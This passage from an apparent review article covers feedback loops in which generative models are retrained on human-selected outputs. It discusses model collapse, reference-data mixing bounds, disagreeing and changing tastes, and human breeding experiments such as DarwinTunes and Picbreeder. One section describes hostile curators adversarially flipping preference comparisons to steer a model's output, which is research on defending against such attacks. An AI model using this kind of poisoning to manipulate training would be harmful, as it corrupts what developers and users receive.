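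The equivalence is surprising because the loop has no reward model and nobody records which images lost. Developers who retrain on people's favourites are doing a kind of preference training, whether they mean to or not. In deliberate preference training, developers choose the penalty's strength, β, and can keep it high, whereas in the loop the penalty weakens with every round. Deliberate preference training can also reduce variety, but a loop of picks with no outside data has nothing to stop the loss.

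### Mixing in reference data

Reference data supplies the missing restraint. Let s be the share of each training set that consists of people's picks, with the rest coming from a reference distribution:

p_{t+1}(x) = (1 − s) · p_ref(x) + s · p_t(x) · H(x)

In the example with s at one half, the first round gives 0.5 · 0.500 + 0.5 · 0.616 = 0.558. The process settles where the push from people's picks equals the pull of the reference data, which happens when

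p − 0.5 = 0.462 · p(1 − p)

At p = 0.61, both sides of the equation equal 0.110. People's taste raises A's share from 50% to 61%, but B doesn't disappear. If only a tenth of the training set came from the reference distribution, A would settle at about 89%.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the loop starts from the reference distribution and the starting rewards vary, the average of e^r stays above its starting value in every later round for any such mixture that contains some picks. The guaranteed margin is small. In the half-and-half example it is 0.017, while the actual gain ends up at about 0.19.

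The second guarantee limits how far the model can drift, and it holds only when s is below 1/K. No image then ever becomes more than (1 − s)/(1 − sK) times as likely as it was in the reference data. For example, if people choose between two images and their picks make up a third of the training set, no image can more than double its original probability. Choosing can multiply an image's probability by at most K, and only the fraction s of that carries over into the next model, so the growth levels off if sK is below 1. When people choose from four images, as Midjourney's users do, the guarantee requires picks to make up less than a quarter of the training data.

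The half-and-half example falls just outside this condition, because s equals 1/K and the bound becomes infinite, but it still settles. Crossing the threshold removes the guarantee but doesn't necessarily cause a problem. The formula also prevents any image from vanishing in any mixture that includes reference data. If half the training data comes from the reference distribution, for example, every image keeps at least half of its reference probability.

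Zhao and colleagues prove that, under the same condition, the loop converges to the same limit from any starting point, and that small changes in reward move this limit only slightly. Ferbach and colleagues had shown that the model stays near the reference data, but not that it converges.

These proofs treat the reference data as a complete distribution, which in practice means an endless supply of new photographs rather than a fixed set that developers reuse. When Alemohammad and colleagues added the same real images to every generation's training set, the models still deteriorated, only more slowly. With enough fresh real images each time, quality and variety stopped declining, and a modest amount of generated data helped. In simulations with bell curves, stronger cherry-picking reduced the amount of generated data that the loop could include without harm. This fits the 1/K condition, which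 also allows fewer picked images when there are more to choose from.

Researchers disagree about how much real data is enough to prevent model collapse, even when nobody is selecting among the generated outputs. *Strong Model Collapse* finds that mixing real and generated data does not generally prevent it unless the generated share shrinks towards zero, while *Preventing Model Collapse* finds that training stays within a bounded region once the ratio of human to generated data passes a threshold.

 

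The most hopeful result comes from Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*. They analyse a bell-curve model that keeps all its old data and adds a new batch each round, with no labels showing which samples are real. The model converges to the true distribution if the batches contain any fixed share of fresh real data above zero, although convergence slows once more than half of each batch is generated. This result probably differs from that of *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) because Turgeman and Tirer's generated samples come from a model that is itself improving, whereas a model that trains on data from a persistently different distribution keeps absorbing the same error. The bounded region in *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) is a weaker guarantee than convergence to the true distribution. None of these results carries over directly to a loop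 in which people choose among the outputs, where the model settles on a version of the real distribution tilted towards their taste.

### Tests on small photographs

Ferbach and colleagues tested their theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as planes, cats and ships. They first trained an image model on the collection's 50,000 training photographs. In each round, the model generated 50,000 new images, a simulated chooser kept 2,500 of them, and the researchers retrained the model on those. The rewards came from a classifier instead of people, and it labels 92.39% of test photographs correctly.

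In one test, the reward was a classifier's estimated probability that an image showed a plane. Over ten rounds, the average reward rose steadily and the output narrowed to images of planes, as the theory predicts.

A second test rewarded confidence, meaning the highest probability the classifier gave to any class. This reward was not designed to favour particular classes, but the classifier was more confident about some than others, so the proportions of the ten classes became more and more unequal. The individual pictures did not obviously get worse, and precision, which measures how closely generated images resemble real ones, went up. But the overall distance from the real photographs grew sharply, which Ferbach and colleagues attribute mostly to the changed class proportions.

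They then repeated the confidence test with two real images for every chosen one. The classes stayed roughly even, and the average reward rose for a while before levelling off. They kept 2,500 images out of 50,000, so each one probably beat 19 others. If so, the condition for bounded drift would have limited the chosen images to 5% of the training data. They made up a third of it, but the run remained stable.

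In these tests, the researchers wrote the reward themselves and used Luce's rule, rather than people, to make the choices. The reward rose, which mainly confirms that the mathematics holds for a real network and a finite sample. The skewed classes are more informative because the researchers did not set out to produce them. Neither the proofs nor the tests address whether people choose among pictures as if they were following one fixed reward.

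### Choosers who make mistakes

In these models the chooser can't be wrong about quality, because reward is defined as whatever people tend to pick. To find out how accurate selection must be, researchers need tasks with right answers. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) studied a generator that mislabels a fraction p of its examples. A chooser then keeps each correctly labeled example with probability φ and each mislabeled one with probability ψ.

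After selection, correct examples outnumber wrong ones if (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ. Rearranging gives the breakdown point:

p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

Feng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the selected examples becomes perfectly accurate if p is below the breakdown point p*, and perfectly inaccurate if p is above it. A chooser who keeps everything has a breakdown point of 0.5. One who keeps 90% of the correct examples and 30% of the wrong ones has a breakdown point of 0.75, so the generator could be wrong almost three times out of four. The chooser can therefore be quite careless, as long as their rate of keeping correct examples is high enough relative to their rate of keeping wrong ones.

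The switch is less sudden with real networks. Feng and colleagues trained a network to calculate eigenvalues, which are numbers that characterise a matrix, and counted an answer as correct if it was within 1%. The network's default answer was correct for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was correct for 60.4% of matrices, but the one the network ranked highest was correct for only 19.2%. An outside chooser should be most useful in cases like this, where the network produces good answers much more often than it can pick them out.

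They then trained new networks on generated answers. Without selection, even 10 million examples produced a worse network than the one that had generated them. A perfect chooser nearly doubled the accuracy. Selection began to help at a p* of about 0.65, which corresponds to a chooser who keeps every correct answer and roughly 54% of the wrong ones.

A model that is good at generating outputs is not necessarily good at selecting them. Feng and colleagues tested selection on news summaries written by the language model Llama 2. A version of Llama 3 that wrote better summaries did about as well as random selection, while Llama 2 selecting from its own summaries produced a better model than the original. *Escaping Collapse* (2025) finds that a small amount of curation can prevent collapse in language models under mild assumptions. In its test on a small set of programming problems, however, no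 selection method was clearly best on problems outside the training set.

Stricter selection is not always better, because rejected examples are lost as training data. In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) simulated a chooser who keeps only difficult examples. Training on everything worked best in three of four situations, and strict selection worked best only when data was plentiful and the generator was already strong. In their theory, keeping the easy examples works better when the generator is weak and the chooser is excellent. They studied classifiers, and doing this with pictures could be harmful, since the easy examples may be the typical ones.

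*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines a case these results don't cover, in which the chooser is wrong in the same direction every time. In the paper, a model estimates an unknown quantity, and a chooser with a rough idea of the answer rejects samples that don't fit it. Early on, this improves the estimate by removing random error. Over many rounds, however, the estimate converges to whatever the chooser believes, so a biased chooser can eventually undo the early improvement. Stricter selection speeds up this convergence.

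Yi and colleagues also tried this with images, training a generator on only 500 handwritten digits. In each round, a program scored the generator's new digits for realism and kept the top 10%. They selected within each numeral separately because the numerals that were easiest to draw would otherwise have dominated, much as some classes did on CIFAR-10. After 40 rounds, the best generator had a distance score of 21.17 from real digits, where lower is better. A generator trained directly on all 60,000 real digits scored 17.56. Without selection, the generator deteriorated severely as it was retrained.

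The generator improved so much because the strongest scoring program was trained on 60,000 real digits, and its selections passed some of that information to the generator. Programs trained on fewer real digits produced smaller gains, and with the weakest ones the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

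## Mathematical models with rival curators and changing tastes

In the loops described so far, everyone who picks an image has the same taste, wants the model to improve and never changes their mind. Researchers have since relaxed these assumptions one at a time. With K images on offer, an image's share of the picks is still its current share times a multiplier, but the way different people's preferences combine in that multiplier changes.

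### People who disagree

Zhao and colleagues add a random amount to the reward of each image on offer, to represent one person's wavering and the differences between people. If the random amount follows the same distribution for every image, a loop without reference data still ends on the images with the highest underlying reward. If the distribution differs between images and K is very large, the loop ends on the images with the highest average of e^reward, which favours divisive images. Suppose everyone gives a sunset a reward of 1, while half of people give an abstract painting 2 and the other half give it −2. The painting's average reward is 0, but its average of e^reward is 3.76, compared with 2.72 for the sunset, so the model ends up producing only the painting.

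However, this model draws the random amount separately for each image, so it describes one person's wavering better than disagreement between people. The same person could love one abstract painting and hate an identical one next to it.

Zhao and colleagues also calculate how much protection reference data gives. If people choose between two images and their picks make up a quarter of the training data, changing every reward by up to 0.1 cannot move the share of any kind of image by more than 2.5 percentage points, however long the loop runs. The proof relies on the 1/K condition, which would allow no picks at all when K is infinite. Yet they show that any positive amount of reference data is enough in that case, provided the starting model can generate the best images. The condition is therefore probably a limitation of the proof more than of the loop, although they leave open what happens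 beyond it.

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, model lasting disagreement. Each pick comes from a person with taste 1 with probability q, and otherwise from a person with taste 2:

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · [q · H₁(x) + (1 − q) · H₂(x)]

H₁ and H₂ are the multipliers for the two tastes. The researchers prove that if K is very large and each group strongly prefers its own favourites, both kinds of image survive, in shares close to q and 1 − q.

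The outcome depends heavily on how strong the preferences are. Suppose 60% of people prefer butterfly A by a reward gap of 1, and 40% prefer butterfly B by the same gap. With very many images on offer, A settles at 72% of the output. If the gap is 3, A settles at 61%, close to the share of people who prefer it. With a gap of 1, B disappears if more than 73% of people prefer A.

The number of images on offer, K, also matters. With two at a time and equally strong preferences, even a 51% majority eventually leads the model to produce only A. The people who like an image can multiply its share by at most K, so they need to make at least 1/K of the picks to keep it in the output if the other side's preference is just as strong. If people chose from four images, as on Midjourney, a minority smaller than a quarter would lose its favourite butterfly to an equally determined majority. A 20% minority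 with a very strong preference would keep the butterfly if the majority cared less, with a gap of 1.

Falahati and colleagues tested their theory on the CIFAR-10 photographs, with each simulated taste favouring one class. They measured variety by entropy, expressed here as the equivalent number of equally common classes. A single taste left 1.0 classes, two equal tastes left 3.0, and five left 5.4. When 40% of picks followed one taste and 60% the other, 2.2 classes remained. With a 30% to 70% split, only 1.0 remained, so the minority had almost no effect. Disagreement can therefore preserve variety without reference data, but it doesn't reliably protect small groups.

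### People who want the model to fail

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, use a similar mixture, except that a share φ of the picks comes from people working against the other users, perhaps because a competitor has hired them. If ordinary users have reward r, hostile users have reward h and K is very large, one round changes the average of e^r by

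(1 − φ) · Var(e^r)/E[e^r] + φ · Cov(e^r, e^h)/E[e^h]

Ordinary users contribute the variance term, which is never negative. The covariance is positive if the hostile group tends to favour the same images as everyone else, and negative if it favours images the others dislike. If the covariance is zero or positive, the average still rises, so a loop can tolerate many careless or eccentric choosers. If it is negative, the average may fall, depending on how many hostile picks there are and how sharply the tastes conflict.

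In the experiment, simulated users ranked the ten CIFAR-10 classes from airplanes down to trucks. With honest choices, the model produced more and more airplanes. Wei and Zhang then reversed 20% of the comparisons used to learn the users' taste, choosing the ones that would do the most damage. The model ended up producing mainly the three classes that users liked least. Reversing a random 20% did much less harm. The model still drew a fair number of airplanes and cars, though results varied between runs.

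The pictures did not get noticeably worse, so a developer who checked only image quality would probably have missed the problem. Adding real photographs brought the classes closer to their proportions in the real data, but did not restore the users' preferred mix. Wei and Zhang conclude that reference data limits how far the model can be pushed but is not a sufficient defence. Removing unusual judgements could exclude a genuine minority.

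### An owner and a public

In both of these mixtures, different people's picks enter the same training set side by side. In practice, people often choose one after another, as when a company filters a model's output and users then share what they like. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, an earlier paper by the same four researchers, study this arrangement. In each round, the owner picks from the current model's images and trains a new model on them. The public then picks from the new model's images, and those picks join the data for later rounds. The paper describes three outcomes:

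- If the owner and the public have the same favourites, the model ends up producing only those.
- If their favourites partly overlap, only the shared ones survive.
- If they share no favourites, the model produces only the owner's, and the public's taste decides which of those remain.

The claim about conflicting favourites matters most, because it would mean that the public could never do more than choose from the owner's menu. It can be checked against the paper's own equations. When K is very large, the multiplier for each choice is proportional to e raised to the chooser's reward. If both sets of picks feed back into the model, a full round gives

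p_{t+1}(x) ∝ p_t(x) · e^r_O(x) · e^r_P(x) = p_t(x) · e^(r_O(x) + r_P(x))

Here r_O is the owner's reward and r_P is the public's. The result is the same in either order, so going first gives no advantage, and the loop ends on the images with the highest sum. Suppose a model starts out drawing three butterflies equally often:

| Butterfly | Owner's reward | Public's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
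| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The paper's theorem predicts that only A survives, because A is the owner's favourite. The equation instead predicts that C, a good compromise but nobody's favourite, makes up 48% of the output after one round and 99.5% after ten. If the public's reward for B were 3, B, the public's favourite, would win instead, even though it is worth nothing to the owner.

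Read literally, the equations instead describe a new model that learns only from the owner's picks. The public then has no influence, even over which of the owner's favourites survive. The claimed ordering doesn't follow from either reading.

The order in which the owner and the public choose does matter slightly when few images are on offer. If each chooses between two images at a time and their preferences are exactly opposite, with a reward gap of 1, the owner's favourite wins if it starts at 50% but loses if it starts below about 44%. This small advantage does not confine the public to the owner's favourites. The public would be confined to them if the owner banned everything else, because public preference cannot raise a probability of zero. Developers' cut-offs, such as the LongCat team's aesthetic threshold, are bans of this kind.

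The paper's experiments are inconclusive. In one, the owner and the public each preferred points inside a different circle. The points gathered in the part of the owner's circle nearest the public's, as the theorem predicts, but the summed reward also peaks there, tied with the nearest edge of the public's circle. In another, a small language model wrote replies for an owner who preferred 1 to 3 words and a public that preferred 5 or 6. The replies settled at around 4 words, which looks like a compromise. However, the paper elsewhere gives the owner's range as 3 to 4 words, which would make the result fit the theorem.

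Falahati and colleagues also prove an impossibility theorem. If the owner and the public have different favourites, the process cannot have all three of these properties:

- **Full coverage:** images that only one side ranks highest keep some share of the output forever.
- **Equal influence:** swapping the two sides' tastes leaves the outcome unchanged.
- **Independence from the starting point:** any two starting models that can draw every image lead to the same outcome.

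These properties can conflict in the butterfly example. Without C, the sums for A and B are equal, so both survive and neither side has more influence, but A and B keep their starting shares. If the public's reward for B rises even slightly, the starting shares no longer affect the outcome, but A disappears.

The theorem is less of a trade-off than it appears, because the paper's results on the three outcomes already rule out full coverage, even without equal influence and independence from the starting point. The researchers also present the theorem too broadly, as a limit on any repeated curation that follows the Bradley-Terry rule. All three properties can hold in the model from Falahati and colleagues' later paper, where the groups' picks enter side by side. If half of people prefer butterfly A, half prefer butterfly B equally strongly, and K is very large, each butterfly settles at 50%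 from any start in which the model can draw both. A developer who wants several tastes to survive should therefore let each group contribute its own picks rather than make every image pass both groups.

### Models that learn from each other

Generated images on the web come from many models, so a developer who collects them also collects other companies' output, filtered by other people's choices. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) study two models, each trained on real data and a mixture of both models' output. They prove that both models stabilize if enough of each one's training data is real. They then ask whether increasing the share of human-chosen images in one model's training data raises that model's average reward once both models have stabilized.

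When a single model is trained on the images people choose, the reward that developers measure rises if people choose by that same reward. With two models it may not rise, because a change in one alters the other, which then alters the first. Suppose people's choices make the first model's images 3 points warmer in colour, as they intended, but also 10 points darker. A second model learns from these images and, for every 2 points of added darkness, returns images that are 1 point colder. This makes the first model's images 5 points colder, so they end up 2 points colder than they started, even though everyone who chose them wanted warmth.

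Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with a text model and an image model, but with their numbers the loop would never settle, because each round multiplies some changes by about −1.64. The colour example does settle, so the point still holds. Zhang and colleagues prove that more human choice is certain to help if it pushes the model in nearly the direction that would raise its reward, and if the other model's response does not change the direction of that push too much.

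They tested this with two image models trained on CIFAR-10, one whose simulated users liked warm colours and one whose users liked cool ones. Half of each model's training data was real, and simulated users chose the other half. They then added 2,000 chosen images to the 8,000 that the warm model trained on in each round. This raised the warm model's reward when at most 30% of its generated data came from the cool model, but lowered it when the share was higher.

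That reversal is less surprising than the colour example, since many of the added images probably reflected the opposite taste. It suggests that before adding more human-chosen images from the web, a developer needs to know who chose them and what they were choosing for.

### Tastes that follow the output

People's tastes may also change in response to the images they see. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe each image by a list of features, and people's taste at each moment by a list of weights on those features. An image's reward is higher when its features match the weights. After every round, the weights move a fraction β of the way towards the average features of the new model's output.

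Without reference data, the loop in this system can end at any image. Wei and colleagues prove that if an image starts with a large enough lead in both the model's output and people's taste, the model eventually draws only that image and people's taste comes to match it, which they call lock-in.

This can happen even when people have no preference at first. Suppose a model draws butterfly A 60% of the time and butterfly B 40% of the time, and people give each a weight of 0.5. The reward gap between A and B is twice the difference in their weights, β is one half, and people choose from very many images, so each round multiplies the odds of A by e^gap.

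In round 1 the gap is 0, so A stays at 60%, but the weight on A moves halfway from 0.50 to 0.60, reaching 0.55. In round 2 the gap is 2 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.2. The odds of A rise from 1.50 to 1.50 × e^0.2 = 1.83, which is a share of 65%. The process then speeds up:

| Round | A's share of output | People's weight on A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.55 |
| 2 | 65% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 73% | 0.66 |
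| 4 | 84% | 0.75 |
| 5 | 94% | 0.84 |
| 6 | 98% | 0.91 |

If B had started at 60%, B would have won in the same way. If people's taste had stayed fixed, A would have remained at 60% forever. A large enough lead for A can overcome a mild initial preference for B. If A starts at 70% and people start with a weight of 0.45 on A and 0.55 on B, A still takes over, whereas B would have won if taste had stayed fixed.

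Lock-in makes approval harder to interpret. By round 6, people in the example like most of the images the model generates, but mainly because they have got used to them. From rising ratings alone, a developer can't tell whether the model has adapted to people's taste or changed it.

Reference data can prevent this. Suppose it is split evenly between the two butterflies. If it makes up a quarter of each training set, A settles at 84% when it starts ahead and at 16% when it starts behind. If it makes up more than half, the output returns to 50% wherever it starts. Near an even split, each percentage point by which A leads in both output and taste becomes about two points among the picks. When picks are less than half of the training data, less than one of those two points reaches the next model, so the lead shrinks.

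Wei and colleagues prove in general that enough reference data produces a single stable outcome, whatever the starting output and taste. For choices as sharp as those in the example, their condition would require more than 99.99% reference data, although just over half is enough.

They tested the system on CIFAR-10 with simulated users who initially cared only about airplanes or only about cats. Without reference data, airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% in 20 rounds in the first case, and cats took over in the second. When 90% of the training data was real, the classes stayed roughly even in both cases. However, β was only 0.01, so users would have kept about 82% of their original weights after 20 rounds even if the output had pulled their taste elsewhere. A fixed taste for airplanes would have produced almost the same result. The experiment is therefore better evidence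 that reference data stabilises the output than that changing taste causes lock-in.

Whoever assembles the reference data also acts as a curator, because their choices enter every round and affect where the system settles. In another test, the researchers wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8% of the output, while simulated users initially preferred airplanes. When evenly mixed real photographs made up half of the training data, all four classes ended up below 8%. A mixture weighted towards those four kept them all above 8% while making up only a third of the data, though it was assumed to cost slightly more to collect.

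### What the models agree on

Repeated choice has a strong effect in all of these models. Zhao and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues each prove that a loop with enough reference data settles down. Without such data, one shared taste removes nearly all variety, but groups with different tastes can preserve it if each group is large enough and contributes its own picks. More human choice raises the reward when one model learns from people with a consistent taste, but may lower it when some choosers are hostile or when another model feeds back a different taste. If tastes change, a higher reward may not mean that the model gives people what they originally wanted.

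In all the experiments on photographs, classifiers and colour formulas supplied the rewards, and no person chose an image. The researchers also set the number of tastes, how strongly they conflicted and how fast they changed. These quantities determine whether a minority's favourite survives and whether an early lead becomes permanent. Researchers can learn their real values only by observing people, including on platforms where people's taste and the images influence each other.

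## Experiments with audiences as selectors

Experiments with real people can separate a filter from feedback if they also include a version in which nobody chooses. Nils Köbis and Luca Mossink made this comparison for a filter, using poems, and the music project DarwinTunes made it for feedback. Most other experiments lack either the version with choosing or the version without it, although several show how choosing can go wrong.

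### Picked outputs and random ones

In *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou* (2021), Köbis and Mossink gave GPT-2, an early language model, the opening lines of human poems and had it write the rest. One version of the experiment used a continuation drawn at random, and the other used the one a person had picked as the best. Readers then tried to tell the machine's poem from the human one, with money at stake. They could do so reliably only when the machine's poem had been drawn at random.

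GPT-2 was the same in both versions of the experiment and was not trained on the selections, so only the filtering can explain the difference. Filtering made the poems harder to tell from human writing, though not necessarily better, and readers still slightly preferred the human poems.

In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander ran a similar test with pictures. About 11,000 people looked at 50 images and said which ones came from AI. The median score was 60%, where guessing would give 50%. But Alexander had chosen the images to avoid obvious signs of AI, which can lower scores considerably. If 70% of a model's pictures contained a visible mistake, and viewers always noticed it and otherwise guessed, they would correctly identify 85% of the model's random pictures, but only 50% after someone removed the flawed ones. The test shows that people struggle to recognise a model's better pictures, but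 it doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from the selection, because Alexander's readers did not also judge a random set.

### Music bred from ratings

MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of Music by Public Choice*, bred music from eight-second loops, each generated by a piece of code, to find out what listeners' choices could produce without a composer. According to New Atlas' *Winners in sonic experiment prosper and evolve, losers become extinct*, the team started with two random loops and let their descendants mix and mutate for 100 generations before anyone chose between them. Visitors to a website then rated the loops from "I can't stand it" to "I love it", without seeing anyone else's ratings.

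Whenever 20 of the 100 loops had a rating, the software paired up the ten highest-rated. Each pair had four offspring, which combined parts of both parents' code with some random changes, and these 20 offspring replaced the 20 rated loops. The population went through 2,513 such generations, with 85,533 ratings from 6,931 listeners.

The loops turned into something like electronic dance music. To measure the improvement, the researchers had listeners re-rate 2,000 loops drawn at random from the whole history. According to Imperial College London's *On the origin of music by means of natural selection* (2012), these listeners did not know how old each loop was. Appeal rose quickly for the first 500 to 600 generations and then levelled off.

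The team also bred control populations that nobody's taste influenced. By generation 100, the loops that listeners had selected had much clearer chords and much more complex rhythms than the controls, so mixing and mutation alone can't account for the change. The software that combined the code stayed the same throughout, but people's choices determined which code it combined, and so what it made next. This experiment gives the clearest evidence of feedback among those in this section.

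Selection worked even though each choice carried little information. The ratings covered 50,480 loops, an average of 1.7 each, so one person's passing opinion often decided whether a loop had descendants. If a rating correlates at only 0.2 with how much listeners in general would like the loop, and quality follows a bell curve, keeping the higher-rated half raises the expected quality of the next batch by about 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 standard deviations. Hardly anyone would notice that gain from filtering once. Each generation replaces a fifth of the population, so the population's average rises by about 0.03. Over 100 generations, the gains could add up to about three standard deviations, provided that offspring fully inherit their parents' quality and the loops stay equally varied.

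The offspring did not fully inherit it, and that is how MacCallum and colleagues explain the plateau. They used the Price equation, a general description of how a population changes under selection. When every parent has the same number of offspring, the equation splits the change in average appeal into two parts:

change = (parents' average − whole batch's average) + (offspring's average − parents' average)

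The first part is the effect of choosing and the second is the effect of copying. Suppose a batch of loops averages 3.0, the ten best average 3.3, and their offspring average 3.0 again. Listeners are still picking the better loops, which raises the average by 0.3, but imperfect copying lowers it by the same amount.

The researchers attribute most of the plateau to copying that became less faithful as the music developed. Robert MacCallum told New Atlas that once the tunes got more complex, random mixing broke up good combinations, so an offspring might inherit two basslines or two tunes. According to Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*, the researchers also estimated which combination of chord clarity and rhythmic complexity listeners would like best, and found that the loops had not reached it, so the music could still have improved.

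In the loops that Ferbach and colleagues analysed, copying is perfect, and progress stops only when the images no longer differ in reward. DarwinTunes stalled before that point because its copying failed to preserve what people liked, and more votes would not have fixed this. A developer who retrains an image model on people's favourites could have the same problem if the training loses what people liked about them.

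Two features of DarwinTunes limit what it can show about art in general. First, its listeners chose to visit the website, and Armand Leroi, one of the researchers, suspected that many were ravers breeding the music they already liked. Second, the changes between generations were random. Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012), in *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution*, object that people who copy a song or a story change it in particular directions because of how they think and remember. They point to experiments in which people learned an artificial language from each other's attempts. The language acquired fundamental properties of real languages even though nobody selected the better versions. A maker's own habits can therefore produce order that looks like the result of an audience's choices. The control populations rule this out for DarwinTunes, but few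 other experiments have such controls.

### Pictures bred without a goal

On the website Picbreeder, users bred pictures in much the same way, except that each person followed their own taste and the site kept everything they published. Each picture was drawn by a small neural network that took a point's position and its distance from the centre and returned a shade for that point. A user looked at 15 pictures and picked one or more, and the software randomly changed the chosen networks to produce the next 15. Once satisfied, the user published a picture, and anyone else could continue from it, which the site called branching.

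Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) report that Picbreeder users had published over 7,500 images within three years of the site's opening in August 2007. About 88% of these branched from an earlier image. The average published image resulted from 151 generations of choices, of which its last user contributed only about 20. Branching matters because a person working alone on this kind of task normally tires after 10 to 20 generations.

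Users bred faces, animals, landscapes and planets, which look markedly different from random pictures drawn by equally complex networks. This difference suggests that people's choices steered the networks towards recognisable things. The comparison was made by eye and is a weaker control than the one in DarwinTunes, but Artbreeder, a later site for breeding images, has no controls.

Picbreeder images that had gone through more generations of selection were not rated much higher. The correlation between an image's total number of generations and its average rating was 0.088, so generations account for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. The result differs from that of DarwinTunes partly because of how Picbreeder was designed. Its users bred what they liked themselves, nobody measured appeal in a blind test, and many images had no ratings. Secretan and colleagues compare the result to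 the way people admire the *Mona Lisa* as much as later art.

The site displayed its top-rated images on the front page, and the researchers thought their figures justified this. A top-rated image had an average of 0.37 children that were themselves top-rated, compared with 0.09 for images in general. But more people also branched from top-rated images, an average of 1.09 users per image compared with 0.27. In both cases, that is about one top-rated child for every three users who branched. This ratio is rough because one user can branch from the same image several times, but it suggests that top-rated images had more top-rated children mainly because more people started from them.

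Picbreeder had 763 top-rated images. Each produced an average of 0.37 top-rated offspring, so together they produced about 280 of the 763. The other 480 or so came from parents that were not top-rated or from random starts. Most of those would never have existed if Picbreeder had used a stricter filter and let people branch only from its most popular images.

In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) found a more surprising effect of filtering too early. They set six images from Picbreeder as targets for the same software. A program replaced the human user and favoured the pictures that most closely matched the target in shades and edges. They ran the search 20 times for each target.

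| Target | Generations when first bred | Searches that reached it, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

Each search could run for 30,000 generations of 150 pictures, or 4.5 million pictures. The skull's original ancestry took 74 generations of 15, or about 1,100 pictures.

Woolley and Stanley explain the failures by looking at the target images' ancestors. The skull's ancestors included pictures resembling a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the eye's early ancestors look nothing like an eye. Users kept those pictures because they liked them as they were. A program that selects for likeness to a skull discards the dish, and a more accurate measure of likeness would give the dish an even lower score. The searches for the simple pattern and the crescent succeeded, but they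 produced networks two to four times larger than the originals because the program had assembled the likeness piece by piece.

The experiment does not show that people are better than programs at reaching a goal. Woolley and Stanley say it is virtually impossible for a person to breed the skull again on purpose, and users who came to Picbreeder with a particular picture in mind often found the site frustrating. The targets are also special because somebody chose them after users had bred them. Picbreeder was bound to produce some striking pictures, but nobody could have predicted this skull.

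The difficulty also depends on how the software draws. Fernando, Eslami and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Art Using Neural Visual Grammars and Dual Encoders*, evolved recognisable apples and tigers from titles set in advance. Their software built pictures from strokes that it could group into objects and move, and their scoring program accepted any apple rather than one particular apple. Woolley and Stanley's finding therefore applies most clearly to a step-by-step search for one exact picture. Modern image models don't search this way, but people who keep only the outputs that fit an established taste may similarly discard a picture that would have led to something new.

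### When people can see what is popular

On most platforms, people see how popular a picture is before they decide whether they like it. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested how seeing popularity affects people's choices of music in their Music Lab experiment, published in 2006. More than 14,000 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest belonged to one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how many times people in their world had downloaded each song.

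Visible popularity made success more unequal and less predictable, as Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) summarise the result in *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*. Every world had the same songs, so differences between worlds had to come from the listeners and from who happened to choose first. Quality still had some effect. The songs that people liked best without seeing the counts rarely did badly in any world, and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but those in between could have almost any outcome.

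Music Lab studied how listeners filter existing songs. Nobody wrote a new song because of the download counts, so the experiment can't show how popularity affects makers. It does show that a popularity count partly reflects earlier popularity. Picsart's remix data would have the same weakness, for example, if members could see how often others had remixed an image.

Gautheron and colleagues extended the idea to people who both choose and create. Their 1,008 participants worked with drawings on a grid of 16 by 16 black or white squares. Each participant saw the 12 latest drawings in a market, chose one, changed between 1 and 24 of its 256 squares, and added the result to the market. The researchers asked them to try to make something that later participants would choose. The experiment had 128 markets, arranged in 64 pairs, and each market ran for 60 rounds. Both markets in a pair began with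 the same drawing, but in only one could participants see how many times earlier participants had chosen each drawing.

Visible popularity made the drawings in a market more alike in their squares, subjects and ancestry. It also made success more unequal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every drawing does equally well and 1 when one drawing gets all the success, rose from 0.61 to 0.69. Markets also took longer to move away from their starting points when popularity was visible.

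The researchers estimated that participants who saw the counts followed popularity much more often, mostly in place of choosing at random, and relied on the qualities of the drawings about as much as before. A count seems to influence people most when they have no strong view of their own.

Participants who saw the counts also drew differently. They altered fewer squares. Their odds of turning a drawing into something fundamentally different were 16% lower, and their odds of extending an existing pattern were 18% higher. The counts seem to have served as feedback to human makers, who adjusted their work to what other people had chosen. Moretti looked for the same adjustment among Conan Doyle's rivals and found little sign of it.

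However, the participants who saw counts also started from different drawings, and people may simply make smaller changes to popular drawings. Gautheron and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these explanations. Participants also never learned how their own drawings did, so they could respond only to other people's success.

Separate raters scored every drawing. In the first 48 rounds, drawings from the markets with visible counts scored lower for aesthetics and creativity. In the last 12 rounds the difference shrank or reversed, but the reversal may be due to chance. If there were no real difference in aesthetics, a gap that large would appear about 14% of the time.

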